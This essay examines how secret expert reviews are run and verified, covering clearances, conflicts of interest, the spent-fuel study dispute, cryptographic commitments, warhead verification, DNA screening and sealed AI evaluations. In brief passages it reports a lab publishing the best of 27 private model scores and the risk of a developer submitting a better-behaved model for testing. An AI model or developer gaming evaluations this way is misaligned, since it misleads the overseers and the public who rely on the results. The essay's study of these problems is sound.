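When the material is classified, the government also decides whom to clear, however the candidates were chosen. The US grants clearances only to citizens, but as an exception, an agency with a compelling reason may give a foreign specialist limited access to a particular program. Investigators also examine a candidate's relatives, business interests and close contacts abroad. For a question like the origin of COVID-19, the scientists who know Wuhan's laboratories best from working with them are likely to have the most contacts to explain.

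The nondisclosure agreement lasts for life unless the government releases the signer from it. People with access to intelligence sources must also submit related writing for official review before publishing it. A scientist whose career depends on publishing may refuse these terms, so the people who accept them are probably more comfortable with secrecy than their colleagues are.

An agency or contractor has to sponsor anyone who applies for a clearance, so it is quicker to pick a reviewer who already has one, often from earlier government or contract work. Requiring a clearance therefore favors people with the kinds of ties that conflict rules are supposed to limit.

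The government can also withdraw a clearance. J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the scientific committee that in 1949 advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the commission revoked his clearance after a hearing in which the charges included his opposition to the bomb. Other advisers must have seen that giving unwelcome advice was risky. The energy secretary voided the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, citing a flawed process.

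### Peter Daszak and the Wuhan mission

International reviews need no American clearance, but they can also be short of independent experts. Peter Daszak, a zoologist, headed EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied bat viruses and had passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In February 2020 he helped organize a statement in The Lancet, a medical journal, condemning "conspiracy theories" that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin. Its 27 signatories declared no competing interests. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Virologists push back on more regulation of viruses made more lethal*, irregularities in EcoHealth's reporting later added to demands for tighter federal review.

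In early 2021 Daszak went to Wuhan as a member of the WHO team. WHO requires its outside experts to declare their interests, and his connection to the institute was public knowledge, but WHO kept him on the team. His knowledge of the institute's scientists and its research on bat viruses was useful. But his organization had a stake in the team's findings, because a leak from work it had supported would have been disastrous for its reputation.

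The mission combined 17 international experts with 17 Chinese ones, so it resembled a panel chosen by opposing sides, except that China also controlled the evidence. Its report called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the same day that the assessment of that possibility had not been extensive enough. There is no evidence that Daszak, one of the 34 experts, changed the result, but his conflict of interest gave readers who distrusted the finding an obvious reason to dismiss it.

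WHO took more care with its next appointments. In October 2021 it named 26 scientists for its new standing advisory group, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *WHO names 26 scientists to new panel on pathogen origins*. It invited public comment on the proposed members before confirming them, much as the National Academies do.

In June 2021 The Lancet asked the statement's signatories to reconsider their disclosures and published a much fuller one from Daszak. The Lancet COVID-19 Commission, a separate group under the economist Jeffrey Sachs, had made Daszak chair of its task force on the pandemic's origins. He recused himself from that work in June, but this was not enough because he and his colleagues belonged to the same small field. Sachs dissolved the whole task force in September because other members also had ties to EcoHealth.

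### The EU's scientific panel on AI

The EU's AI Act provides for a panel of independent experts to advise the European Commission on general-purpose AI models. The Commission selects up to 60 members for two-year terms. They need current expertise in AI and must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests, which American advisers generally don't have to do. The Commission's AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts.

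The Commission, a government sponsor, chooses its own advisers, so it could favor people who agree with its approach. But the panel can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, without being asked if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. NSABB's members have no comparable way to act when NIH does not convene them. The independent experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model can include panel members.

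The independence rule excludes a company's employees, but it is less clear whether it should also exclude a professor whose laboratory uses computing donated by a developer, or an engineer who recently left a developer and still owns shares in it. Many of the people who know how developers train the largest models have ties like these. Excluding them would leave the panel short of recent inside experience, while admitting them would weaken the promise of independence.

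### When the people who know have a stake

Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest can make a review worse. Suppose a specialist with a conflict recognizes 90 percent of dangerous projects but reports only 70 percent of those she recognizes. She reports 63 percent of all dangerous projects and approves the other 37 percent. An independent scientist from a neighboring field who recognizes half of them, and reports every one he recognizes, approves 50 percent. The specialist catches more dangerous projects than he does as long as she reports more than about 56 percent of those she recognizes.

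If two independent scientists each recognize half of the dangerous projects, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 25 percent. Two specialists with the same funder may keep quiet about the same projects, in which case the second adds very little. A committee can therefore tolerate gaps in its members' knowledge more easily than a bias they all share, as long as the gaps are different. In practice the gaps will overlap somewhat, because scientists from neighboring fields often learned from the same textbooks.

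A committee can also let a conflicted specialist explain the work while others decide. WHO could have asked Daszak to brief its team on the institute's research without making him a member. He would then have had no vote, but the members would still have depended on what he told them, so they would have needed at least one other specialist who could recognize an evasive answer. That person could be a retired researcher or come from a rival laboratory or a country that funds its own work. A rival is biased too, but possibly in the opposite direction, and members can ask each specialist about the other's claims.

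Sometimes the only available specialist has a serious conflict of interest. The National Academies' rule is a sensible minimum in such cases. It requires the appointing body to name the specialist, describe the conflict and explain why the conflict was unavoidable. The body can usually do this without revealing anything about the hazard.

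## Who decides what a reviewer may tell the public?

The body that appoints a specialist can usually disclose her conflict of interest without revealing anything about the hazard. Publishing her findings is harder, because the holder of the secret information often keeps control over them after giving her access. In 2004 a National Academies committee finished a secret study of how terrorists might attack stored nuclear fuel. A public version came out about nine months later, and in the meantime the agency under review publicly disputed the findings.

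### What a reviewer gives up

A reviewer's nondisclosure agreement also covers the report she writes. The report is usually classified too, because a document that restates secret information takes on the classification of its sources. Even if she thinks her conclusions reveal nothing secret, she can't release them until an official agrees.

Many agencies require prepublication review of what a cleared reviewer later writes on the subject. The agency marks passages to delete or reword, and the reviewer can negotiate or sue. Courts have held that an agency may delete only classified information from a former employee's writing, but they generally defer to the agency's explanation of why a passage is secret.

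An author who skips the review can be penalized even for a book that reveals no secrets. In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that Snepp had broken his agreement and had to give up his profits.

Companies get similar control by contract. For example, OpenAI reserves the right to ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence. A reviewer who breaks such a contract usually risks being sued and losing access rather than going to prison.

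### The dispute over the spent-fuel study

Nuclear plants keep used fuel in pools of water because the fuel stays hot for years. After the attacks of September 2001, a group of independent scientists warned that terrorists could drain a pool and start a fire "significantly worse than Chernobyl". Wald (2005), in *Agencies Fight Over Report on Sensitive Atomic Wastes*, recounts the dispute that followed.

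Congress asked the National Academies for independent advice. It wanted a classified report within six months and an unclassified summary "for unlimited public distribution", according to the National Academies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates the plants, arranged the study and supported it with a grant. It also held much of the secret information and was itself a subject of the review, because it had repeatedly said that the pools were safe.

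The committee delivered the classified report in July 2004, and the Academies sent the Commission a draft public version in November. The Commission objected to its release. An official told Wald that the problem was "aggregation", meaning that the draft contained no secret facts but readers could learn something useful by combining the facts it did contain. Aggregation can be dangerous. For example, a train timetable and a list of cargoes may each be harmless, but together they show when a dangerous cargo will pass. But the objection is hard for authors to answer, because no single sentence is at fault and they may not know what to cut.

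In March 2005 the Academies took the unusual step of sending their own version to members of Congress. It contained no classified information but included some that was "safety sensitive". A few days later, on March 14, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2005) sent lawmakers a public letter and report, with a secret attachment. The Commission agreed with many of the committee's points but called some attack scenarios unreasonable and said some recommendations lacked a sound technical basis. A spokesman told Wald that this was not a response to the Academies, and congressional committees had in fact asked the Commission to report on what it was doing.

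William Colglazier, the Academies' executive officer, called the Commission's public description of the study incomplete and therefore "less than accurate". One of the study's authors and two of its peer reviewers agreed, but they could not discuss the study's contents or correct the description because the Commission insisted that the study remain classified.

The dispute then ended quickly. The Commission gave the Academies a new review of the draft on March 29, and the two staffs reached an agreement the next day, according to a later Commission letter. The Academies released the public version on April 6, about five months after submitting the first draft. Newspapers had begun covering the dispute, and Representative Edward Markey had written to the Commission to complain. The timing suggests that publicity helped, although the Commission had also ordered its staff to take another look.

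### Which conclusions survived

The public report kept all of the classified report's findings, according to the note to readers in its formal edition, *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006). The National Research Council, the Academies' operating arm, said it had slightly reworded some findings and removed details that might help terrorists. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said in a letter to Markey that the public version kept the vast majority of the information in the draft the commission had reviewed.

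The National Academies' summary told readers that a successful attack on a pool would be difficult but possible, and that a spreading fire could release large amounts of radioactive material. It said that plants could probably make a fire less likely by rearranging the fuel and installing water sprays. Sealed dry casks had security advantages over pools, but only for older fuel. Thieves would find it difficult to steal enough fuel for a significant "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material.

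Comparing the public report with the Commission's earlier account shows what the delay had kept from readers.

| Subject | The Commission's account, March 14 | The public report, April 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fire in a drained pool | The finding is in the secret attachment, but the reply, that a large release is extremely unlikely, is public | Under some conditions, an attack could start a spreading fire and release large quantities of radioactive material |
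| Security since 2001 | Plants have made a number of improvements | The same, but the Commission gave the committee too little information to judge them |
| Moving fuel to dry casks sooner | The cover letter says the committee found this prudent | The Commission might find it prudent at some plants, after studying each one |

The finding about fire in the first row contains no instructions for draining a pool, and independent scientists had already published a similar claim. For three weeks the public could read the Commission's response to the finding but not the finding itself.

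The missing sentence about security is more ambiguous because the classified wording is unavailable. The Commission may have left the sentence out, or the committee may have added it later. Elsewhere in its account, the Commission did acknowledge that the committee had complained about missing information, and said it had supplied more in February.

The Commission's cover letter overstated a finding on dry casks that its own enclosed report quoted correctly. This made the committee's position easier to dismiss as extreme. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who had co-written the original warning and reviewed the Academies' study, thought the study had not gone nearly far enough in urging dry storage, and told Wald he found it "peculiar" that the Commission said it had. Reporters were also misled by the secrecy. The Spokesman-Review's *Report challenges N-storage* said the study wanted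 the government to speed up the removal of fuel from the pools, a step the public version left for further analysis.

### Telling dangerous detail from an unwelcome conclusion

When an agency removes dangerous detail, readers still get the conclusion, with less evidence for it, but removing an unwelcome conclusion leaves them with a different idea of the risk. In the spent-fuel case, the size and placement of an explosive would be dangerous detail, while the finding that a fire was possible was a conclusion. The Spokesman-Review reported that some officials who had seen the study suspected the Commission of suppressing embarrassing criticism.

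Outsiders can't read the missing passages, but they can check whether the holder publishes favorable findings from the same secret work. The Commission told Congress that its security assessments, many of them classified, "clearly show" that stored fuel is adequately protected. If a favorable one-sentence summary is safe to print, an equally general unfavorable one often is too, but not always, because news that a defense is weak may attract attackers, while news that it is strong may deter them. One-sided disclosure is therefore a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove a cover-up.

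Readers can also ask whether the stated reason for withholding a report is about security. In 2003 the National Nuclear Security Administration dissolved its outside advisory committee and held back the committee's last report. An official told Government Executive that one of the agency's offices wanted to withhold the 35-page report as "dated" and "sensitive" (*Energy Department might not release disbanded committee's report*, 2003). Old information can still be sensitive, but being out of date is a reason to publish it with a correction.

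A statement from the reviewers is better evidence than either of these signs. The National Research Council and the committee both vouched that the public report accurately summarized the secret one. METR did something similar when it commented on Anthropic's redactions. Such a statement is most useful when the reviewers are free to refuse to make it.

The committee also proposed telling the public the general kinds of threat under study and the general steps taken against them. Plant operators could learn about specific weaknesses and remedies, but not how to carry out an attack. The National Research Council reported that secrecy was already slowing repairs, because operators and even the Commission's staff had trouble sharing information about vulnerabilities. The Commission agreed that operators needed more information and said it was arranging clearances for three to five people at each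 operating reactor site.

### The Pentagon's withdrawn test reports

The aggregation argument came up again in 2026, this time about what AI could learn by reading public reports. The Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E) checks whether weapons work before the military buys them in large numbers. Congress created it in 1983 and requires it to report every year. On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to its annual reports going back 25 years, according to POGO. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to use the collection.

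Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* quotes the department as saying that adversaries could use AI and other tools to combine unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". AI probably makes this easier, since software can compare 25 years of test results much faster than a team of analysts can.

But withdrawing old reports protects little, because any serious adversary could have copied them years ago. POGO found on August 17 that anyone who knew the addresses could still open the files on the department's website, and it has posted links to them. The official reason is stronger for future reports, which adversaries do not yet have, but the office could remove the technical details of a fault and still publish its overall verdict on whether the weapon works. The Pentagon also withdrew the reports for a time after September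 11, 2001, but gave journalists paper copies, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel.

The removal may also be illegal. POGO cites one law that requires an unclassified annual report with no limits on distribution, and another that requires the Pentagon to post its mandatory reports to Congress on a public website. In its statement, the department did not explain how a security concern could override these laws.

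Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected in August that public reports help make sure the military fixes serious defects before they injure or kill service members. They asked for answers by August 26, Military Times reported. Their letter, posted by Warren's office (2026), also cites a Government Accountability Office finding that a reorganization had reduced the ability of the Pentagon's weapons testing office to oversee tests. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered cuts to the testing office in 2025, which Military Times puts at about 74 percent of its staff and nearly 80 percent of its budget. The testing office then dropped 90 weapons programs from its oversight list, although some had been canceled or merged, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

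The same department has cut both the testing and public access to the results, which makes the security explanation harder to accept at face value but doesn't disprove it. The officials who stopped the federal AI institute's reports in June also left outsiders to guess how much each motive mattered.

### What a dissenting reviewer can do

A reviewer who thinks the public is being misled has several options under US law, and their legal risks differ greatly.

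| Option | Legal risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Record a minority view | Very little if it stays within the authorized report | The holder may leave it out of the public version |
| Resign | None for leaving, but the secrecy agreement still applies | The public may never learn the reason |
| Go to an inspector general | Lawful through approved channels, though retaliation is possible | The complaint may fall outside the inspector's authority |
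| Go to Congress | Lawful if the recipients may see the material; otherwise she risks prosecution | Members may be unable to repeat it in public |
| Leak classified information | Up to ten years in prison for each count under the Espionage Act | She cannot control how others use it |

A minority view is useful to the public only if the published version includes it. The board's report printed the reasons of the six dissenters on the H5N1 papers, but the CIA left the agencies' dissents on Iraq out of its 2002 white paper. Because agencies mark classified documents paragraph by paragraph, a dissenter can put her main objection in a paragraph without secret details and ask for it to be marked unclassified. Leaving that paragraph out is then harder to justify.

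Outsiders learn very little from an unexplained resignation. Two members of the spent-fuel committee resigned in February and March 2004, a few months before it finished its work. The National Research Council gives the dates but no reasons, so the members may have disagreed with their colleagues or run out of time.

Inspectors general investigate misconduct within agencies. Representative Edward Markey asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general to find out whether the commission had improperly kept information from Congress and the public (Markey's office, 2005). In the intelligence agencies, a 1998 law lets employees and contractors report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and, through that process, to the congressional intelligence committees. The law covers serious abuses and violations but excludes differences of opinion about public policy. A reviewer who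 finds falsified test data has a strong case, but one who thinks her colleagues underestimated a risk may be told that she merely disagrees with them. A professor who serves as an unpaid adviser may also have less protection than an employee.

Federal rules forbid agencies to revoke a clearance as punishment for a lawful complaint, but most appeals of a revocation are decided within the executive branch. Some people who complained through the approved channel were later investigated. In 2002 three former National Security Agency employees and a congressional aide complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about a wasteful surveillance program. Five years later FBI agents searched their homes while looking for the source of a leak to a newspaper, though prosecutors charged none of the four.

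The Academies went through Congress in 2005, when they sent lawmakers their own version of the spent-fuel report. This worked partly because Congress had requested the study and the Academies had removed the classified information. An individual reviewer with a secret document would need to find a committee whose members and staff are authorized to receive it, and let the committee decide what to do.

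Leaking classified information is by far the riskiest choice for a reviewer. US courts have generally not let defendants argue that a disclosure served the public interest. Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, was sentenced in 2018 to five years and three months in prison for sending a news site one classified report on Russian hacking of election systems. Whoever leaked Osterholm's letter about the H5N1 meeting took a much smaller risk, because the letter was not classified.

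## What can the public verify without seeing the secret?

A leak can expose a bad review, but the leaker may go to prison, and a leak may never happen. Outsiders can check a good deal without one if they separate whether the review was fair from whether the hazard is real. A panel can be right or wrong about a virus however well it was run. Reviewers can safely publish most facts about how they worked. The hazard claim is harder to check, but cryptographers and physicists have found ways to confirm some facts about objects and files that outsiders aren't allowed to see.

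### What a review can publish about itself

| What to publish | What readers can then judge | A case where readers lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' names and interests | Whether the panel had the right expertise, and who had a stake | The US health department's panel on enhanced pathogens |
| The questions asked | Whether the verdict answers what the public wants to know | The March 2012 vote on the H5N1 papers, when officials had ruled out restricted access |
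| Material seen and material refused | How much evidence the verdict rests on | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's first public account of the spent-fuel study |
| Votes and dissents | How divided the reviewers were | The CIA's 2002 white paper on Iraq |
| The reviewer's own statement on redactions | Whether the cuts changed the conclusions | The 2023 intelligence report on COVID-19 |
| A date for later disclosure | Whether the reasoning holds up | JASON's study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam, secret for 36 years |

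These details can usually be made public without describing the hazard. The exact questions matter because a narrow question can produce a misleadingly reassuring answer. A panel asked only whether a laboratory follows its safety rules may truthfully say yes, even if the experiment should never have begun.

A list of the material a reviewer was refused can reveal sensitive information, but general descriptions are often enough. An entry such as "staff messages about the March test" identifies what the reviewer was not shown without revealing what the messages said. A reviewer's statement on redactions, like METR's comments on Anthropic's, lets readers rely on the reviewer's word about the missing text instead of the word of the secret's holder.

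A disclosure date requires the holder to argue for any extension, instead of leaving outsiders to argue for the release of a document they haven't read. Some hazards don't expire. For example, a method for making a pathogen could be as dangerous in 20 years as it is now. In those cases the holder could release the verdict and the reasoning on the agreed date and keep the method secret.

### Announcing a review before it starts

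Readers also need to know that a review is under way, because otherwise they can't tell what the lack of a published result means. In the earlier invented example, 200 of 1,000 secret projects are dangerous, and a careful reviewer clears 10 percent of the dangerous ones and 90 percent of the safe ones. Suppose the holders publish only the clearances.

If the holders announce every review in advance, the public hears nothing further about 180 dangerous projects and 80 safe ones. The public can update on this silence by the same rule it applies to a clearance, which raises the estimated risk that a project is dangerous to 180 in 260, or about 69 percent. A published objection would raise it to the same level, so the holders gain nothing by hiding one.

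Now suppose that the holders announce nothing and have only half of the projects reviewed, chosen without regard to danger. The public then hears nothing about 190 dangerous projects and 440 safe ones, so the chance that any one of these is dangerous is only about 30 percent. Of those 630 projects, 500 never had a review, and the public can't tell them from the 130 that failed one.

The announcement should include a due date. If a fifth of the announced reviews ran late, silence would indicate a risk of about 45 percent instead of 69, and any holder with a bad result could claim to be waiting for the report.

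Unannounced reviews also let a holder try several reviewers and publish the first clearance. If each reviewer has a 10 percent chance of clearing a dangerous project, and their mistakes are unrelated, trying three raises the chance of at least one clearance to 27 percent. AI companies have done something similar with performance tests. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one leading laboratory tested 27 private versions of its models on a public ranking site and then published the best score.

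Some agencies cannot announce a review because the project's existence is secret. They could still publish yearly totals of reviews begun, projects cleared and projects refused, which would at least show whether the reviewers ever reject a project.

### Proving that nobody altered a document

A holder who promises to release a report in ten years could rewrite it before then. Readers can detect this with a cryptographic commitment, which uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and for a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same string.

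The reviewer adds a long random number to her report, computes the hash of the two together, and publishes only the hash. Years later she releases the report and the number, and anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published hash. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, an outsider who suspected that the entire report was the word "cleared" could hash that word and see whether it matched.

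She can also commit to each paragraph separately. Readers of a redacted version can then confirm that the paragraphs they have are genuine while the others stay secret. Separate commitments to the classified spent-fuel report would have let readers check, once its text came out, whether the sentence about missing security information was in the original.

Anthropic uses commitments for the security flaws that its AI models find in open-source software, because publishing a flaw before anyone has repaired it would help attackers. On its vulnerability dashboard, Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 hashes as of November 2, one for each finding. Until Anthropic notifies the software's maintainers, an entry consists of a hash and a date. After notifying them, Anthropic adds the severity and the date of discovery. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends.

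The commitment date is the weak point, because Anthropic takes it from its own records and acknowledges that it can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. An outsider can be sure only that a commitment existed by the time someone else saved a copy of the page. A reviewer could avoid this problem by sending her hash to an independent archive on the day she finishes.

A commitment also can't show that a document is true, since a false report can be hashed too. A dishonest holder could commit to two opposite verdicts and later reveal only the convenient one. Readers can catch this only if they have the full list of commitments and the holder must account for every entry. Anthropic keeps withdrawn entries on its list and marks them as such, which makes it harder to drop an awkward one unnoticed.

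### Comparing warheads without looking inside

Past arms control treaties concentrated on missiles and bombers, partly because inspectors had no reliable way to confirm that a warhead was real without learning how to build one. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *Nature* based on a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

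The inspector compares a declared warhead with a reference warhead that she already believes is genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead into a row of detectors, where the neutrons leave bubbles. The pattern of bubbles would reveal the secret design, so the host country adds bubbles to the detectors beforehand, out of the inspector's sight. Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 1,000 bubbles per detector, and the reference warhead would produce 300 in one of them. The host puts 700 in that detector. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to 1,000, apart from random variation. The inspector could have predicted that result without the test, so she learns nothing about the design.

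A host with a fake warhead could prepare detectors to match the fake. To guard against this, the inspector randomly assigns the sets of detectors to the warheads. With one reference and one fake, the host has a 50 percent chance that the sets end up in the right places. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) calculate the odds for ten items, assuming that a mismatched pair has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck. The host's best strategy is to present nine fakes with nine matching sets. The one set prepared honestly has a 10 percent chance of going to the reference warhead, so the host's chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent. Three independent rounds would reduce this to about 0.7 percent.

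A host who cheats has a 50 percent chance of passing a test with two films. The probability that the objects are identical after a pass also depends on how far the inspector trusted the host beforehand. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of such methods, confuses the two probabilities when it states that a pass on two films means a 50 percent probability that the objects are identical.

Philippe and colleagues also tested the method, using two-inch cubes of steel and aluminum instead of warheads and hiding them under a metal hood. They used seven detectors, repeated each test ten times and added up the counts, for an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. When the hidden object matched the reference, the totals varied randomly around that number, as the theory predicts. The experimenters clearly detected a left-to-right swap of the cube pattern, an added steel cube and a missing steel cube.

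Replacing one steel cube with an aluminum one was harder to detect. If the objects had been identical, the result would have had a probability of 1.3 percent, so an inspector using a 5 percent threshold would have detected the substitution, but one using a 1 percent threshold would have missed it. The authors suggest stricter criteria or more repetitions for changes this small. They tested only one angle and one neutron energy, and used no nuclear material.

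A match proves that two objects are the same, but not that either is a warhead. If the reference is a fake, a set of identical fakes will pass. One suggestion is that the inspector pick the reference herself from a missile or bomber in active service, since a country is unlikely to arm its own forces with dummies. Guards and seals must then keep anyone from swapping it. The method also cannot find warheads that the host never declared.

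Later work has addressed some of the technical limits. The experiment in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* used slower neutrons, which different isotopes absorb differently, so inspectors could compare materials as well as shapes. But according to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, nobody has yet fully worked out an optimal procedure. The prototype in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs so that countries can show that their secret warhead records comply with a treaty. Someone must still confirm that the records match the warheads in storage.

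### Screening DNA orders in private

Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders against a list of dangerous sequences, but a customer's sequence may be a trade secret, and the list is itself an information hazard, especially where it includes little-known threats. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system that compares an order with the list without revealing either.

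Hashing the ordered DNA and the hazard list and comparing the results would not keep the list secret, because the pieces are short. A piece of DNA 30 letters long has about 10¹⁸ possible versions (4³⁰), and anyone trying to read the list could hash guesses, starting with the much smaller number of pieces found in known viruses. SecureDNA therefore adds a secret key and keeps it from both sides.

1. The company's software cuts the order into short pieces and disguises each one with a random number.
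2. Separate computers, called keyservers, scramble the disguised pieces with the secret key. They can't read the pieces.
3. The company's software removes the disguise, which leaves pieces that only the key could have produced.
4. A database of hazards, scrambled with the same key, checks for exact matches and returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied".
5. The company gets a signed and dated record of how many pieces the system checked, and against which version of the list.

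No single keyserver has the whole key. In one arrangement, any three of five keyservers can do the scrambling together, so a thief would have to break into three at about the same time. The keyservers also limit the number of requests, which keeps a customer from reconstructing the list by guessing.

The developers ran the system on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made, totaling 67 million base pairs. It would have denied 0.41 percent of the genes. The developers found that each denied sequence was closely related to a listed hazard, so they counted no random false alarms. The trial did not measure how many dangerous orders the system would miss.

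Outsiders have since been able to examine the software without seeing the list, because the developers had published the source code. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) reported a flaw in how the computers identified one another, which weakened the limit on requests. They told the developers, who fixed it in the next version. They did not review the design of the underlying cryptography. The developers also told them that security depends in part on monitoring, which uses code they had not seen.

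The signed record is good evidence that a company screened something, but it doesn't prove that the company then made the sequence it screened. The developers assume that participating companies want to avoid making hazards. The public also has to trust the contents of the list. Baum and colleagues write that, by design, nobody knows the whole list, while Sherman and colleagues describe a curator who fills it. Either way, a customer whose order passes can't tell whether the sequence is harmless or the list has a gap.

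### Testing an AI model that nobody may copy

AI testing has a similar problem. A developer doesn't want to hand over its model, and a tester doesn't want the questions to end up in the model's training data, whether by accident or on purpose. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models examined.

One solution is a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the owner can't read it. One side rents a machine with an enclave and loads software that both sides have agreed on. The chip then signs a hash of that software, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Each side can rebuild the software from its public code and confirm that the hash matches, or rely on someone else who has done so. The developer uploads the model and the tester uploads the questions only after this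 check. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down. If either side wants to hide part of its code, the software can restrict the hidden part to approved operations that cannot send data out.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a first trial in 2024 that used public stand-ins for the secrets. The nonprofit OpenMined, the British institute and Anthropic tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to move the files and run the test. People spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run.

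On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test with real secrets on both sides, in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, tested it with unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's internal numbers, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

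Trask and colleagues say this does not remove the need for trust. A cloud company could still break the secrecy if it colluded with the chip's manufacturer or if the manufacturer's secrets leaked. In this pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud service, so it operated the machine that held the questions it was not supposed to see. The testers therefore depended heavily on the chipmakers. Renting the machine from a Google competitor would have been a stronger arrangement. Most of the paper's authors work for Google or for OpenMined, which makes the software.

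An enclave can prove which software ran, but the developer could upload a better-behaved model than the one it sells. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for the public to check that the two models are the same. The enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result, and publishes it in a permanent log. When a customer later uses the model inside an enclave, the chip confirms that the model's hash matches the one in the log.

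Their prototype ran a small public model, Llama 3.1, on ordinary processors and produced about 2 tokens (roughly, word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 on a graphics chip. The paper also gives a lower figure, 21.7 times, which leaves out the extra cost of the enclave. Newer graphics chips have built-in enclaves, which Trask and colleagues say add less than 5 percent to the computing, so cost may not be a lasting obstacle.

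Schnabl and colleagues also note that running the same test on chips from several manufacturers makes a false result harder to produce, because a customer can choose which chip to believe. But it makes the secrets less safe, because one compromised chip is enough to leak them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology offers a simpler arrangement, in which both sides trust a public agency. Under a program it announced in July 2026, developers submit models, other groups submit datasets, and the agency tests the models on data the developers cannot see, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. This arrangement needs no special hardware, but developers must be willing to let the government run their models.

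None of these arrangements can show whether the tester asked the right questions. Secrecy makes this harder to judge because the public can't read the questions. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to make sure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of a test. A tester could let a second group of experts read the questions in confidence.

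A sealed test of a finished model would also not have uncovered what METR learned about Anthropic's training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special hardware that could prove a developer ran particular tests at regular intervals during training. This would extend testing to the earlier stages, but only for problems that an automated test can detect.

### Repeating the work without access

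Outsiders can sometimes test a claim without seeing the secret file. Biologists used a recording from journalists to trace the Havana sound to crickets, and a laboratory test of pasteurization later weakened the alarming estimate about poisoned milk. Neither group needed permission from the holder of the secret. This works only when outsiders can obtain what the claim is about, so the "type H" toxin stayed unchecked while one laboratory had the only strain.

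Replication can also be dangerous. A team that repeated the H5N1 experiments to find out how easy they were would have made another risky virus and trained more people to make one. Testing only one part of a claim is safer, as the milk researchers did with pasteurization.

Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview are a useful test of how much outsiders can verify. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser, but gave only about 50 organizations access to it, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). Flyingpenguin's blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the model's 244-page safety document contained no count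 of unknown flaws, no breakdown by severity and no false-alarm rate.

By November Anthropic had published much of this on its dashboard. Six outside security firms, hired by Anthropic, had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94.2 percent of those they reviewed. Anthropic gave priority to the most serious flaws, so the rate may differ for the rest. The figures also combine results from Mythos and other Claude models, so they can't confirm the April claim exactly.

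The repairs are better evidence than the firms' reviews, because the people who maintain the software don't work for Anthropic and can test a reported flaw without access to the model. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew that maintainers had fixed 629 of them. Anyone can read the published fixes and see what was wrong. But the fixes don't show how much people helped the model, or how many of the same flaws an attacker would have found without the model.
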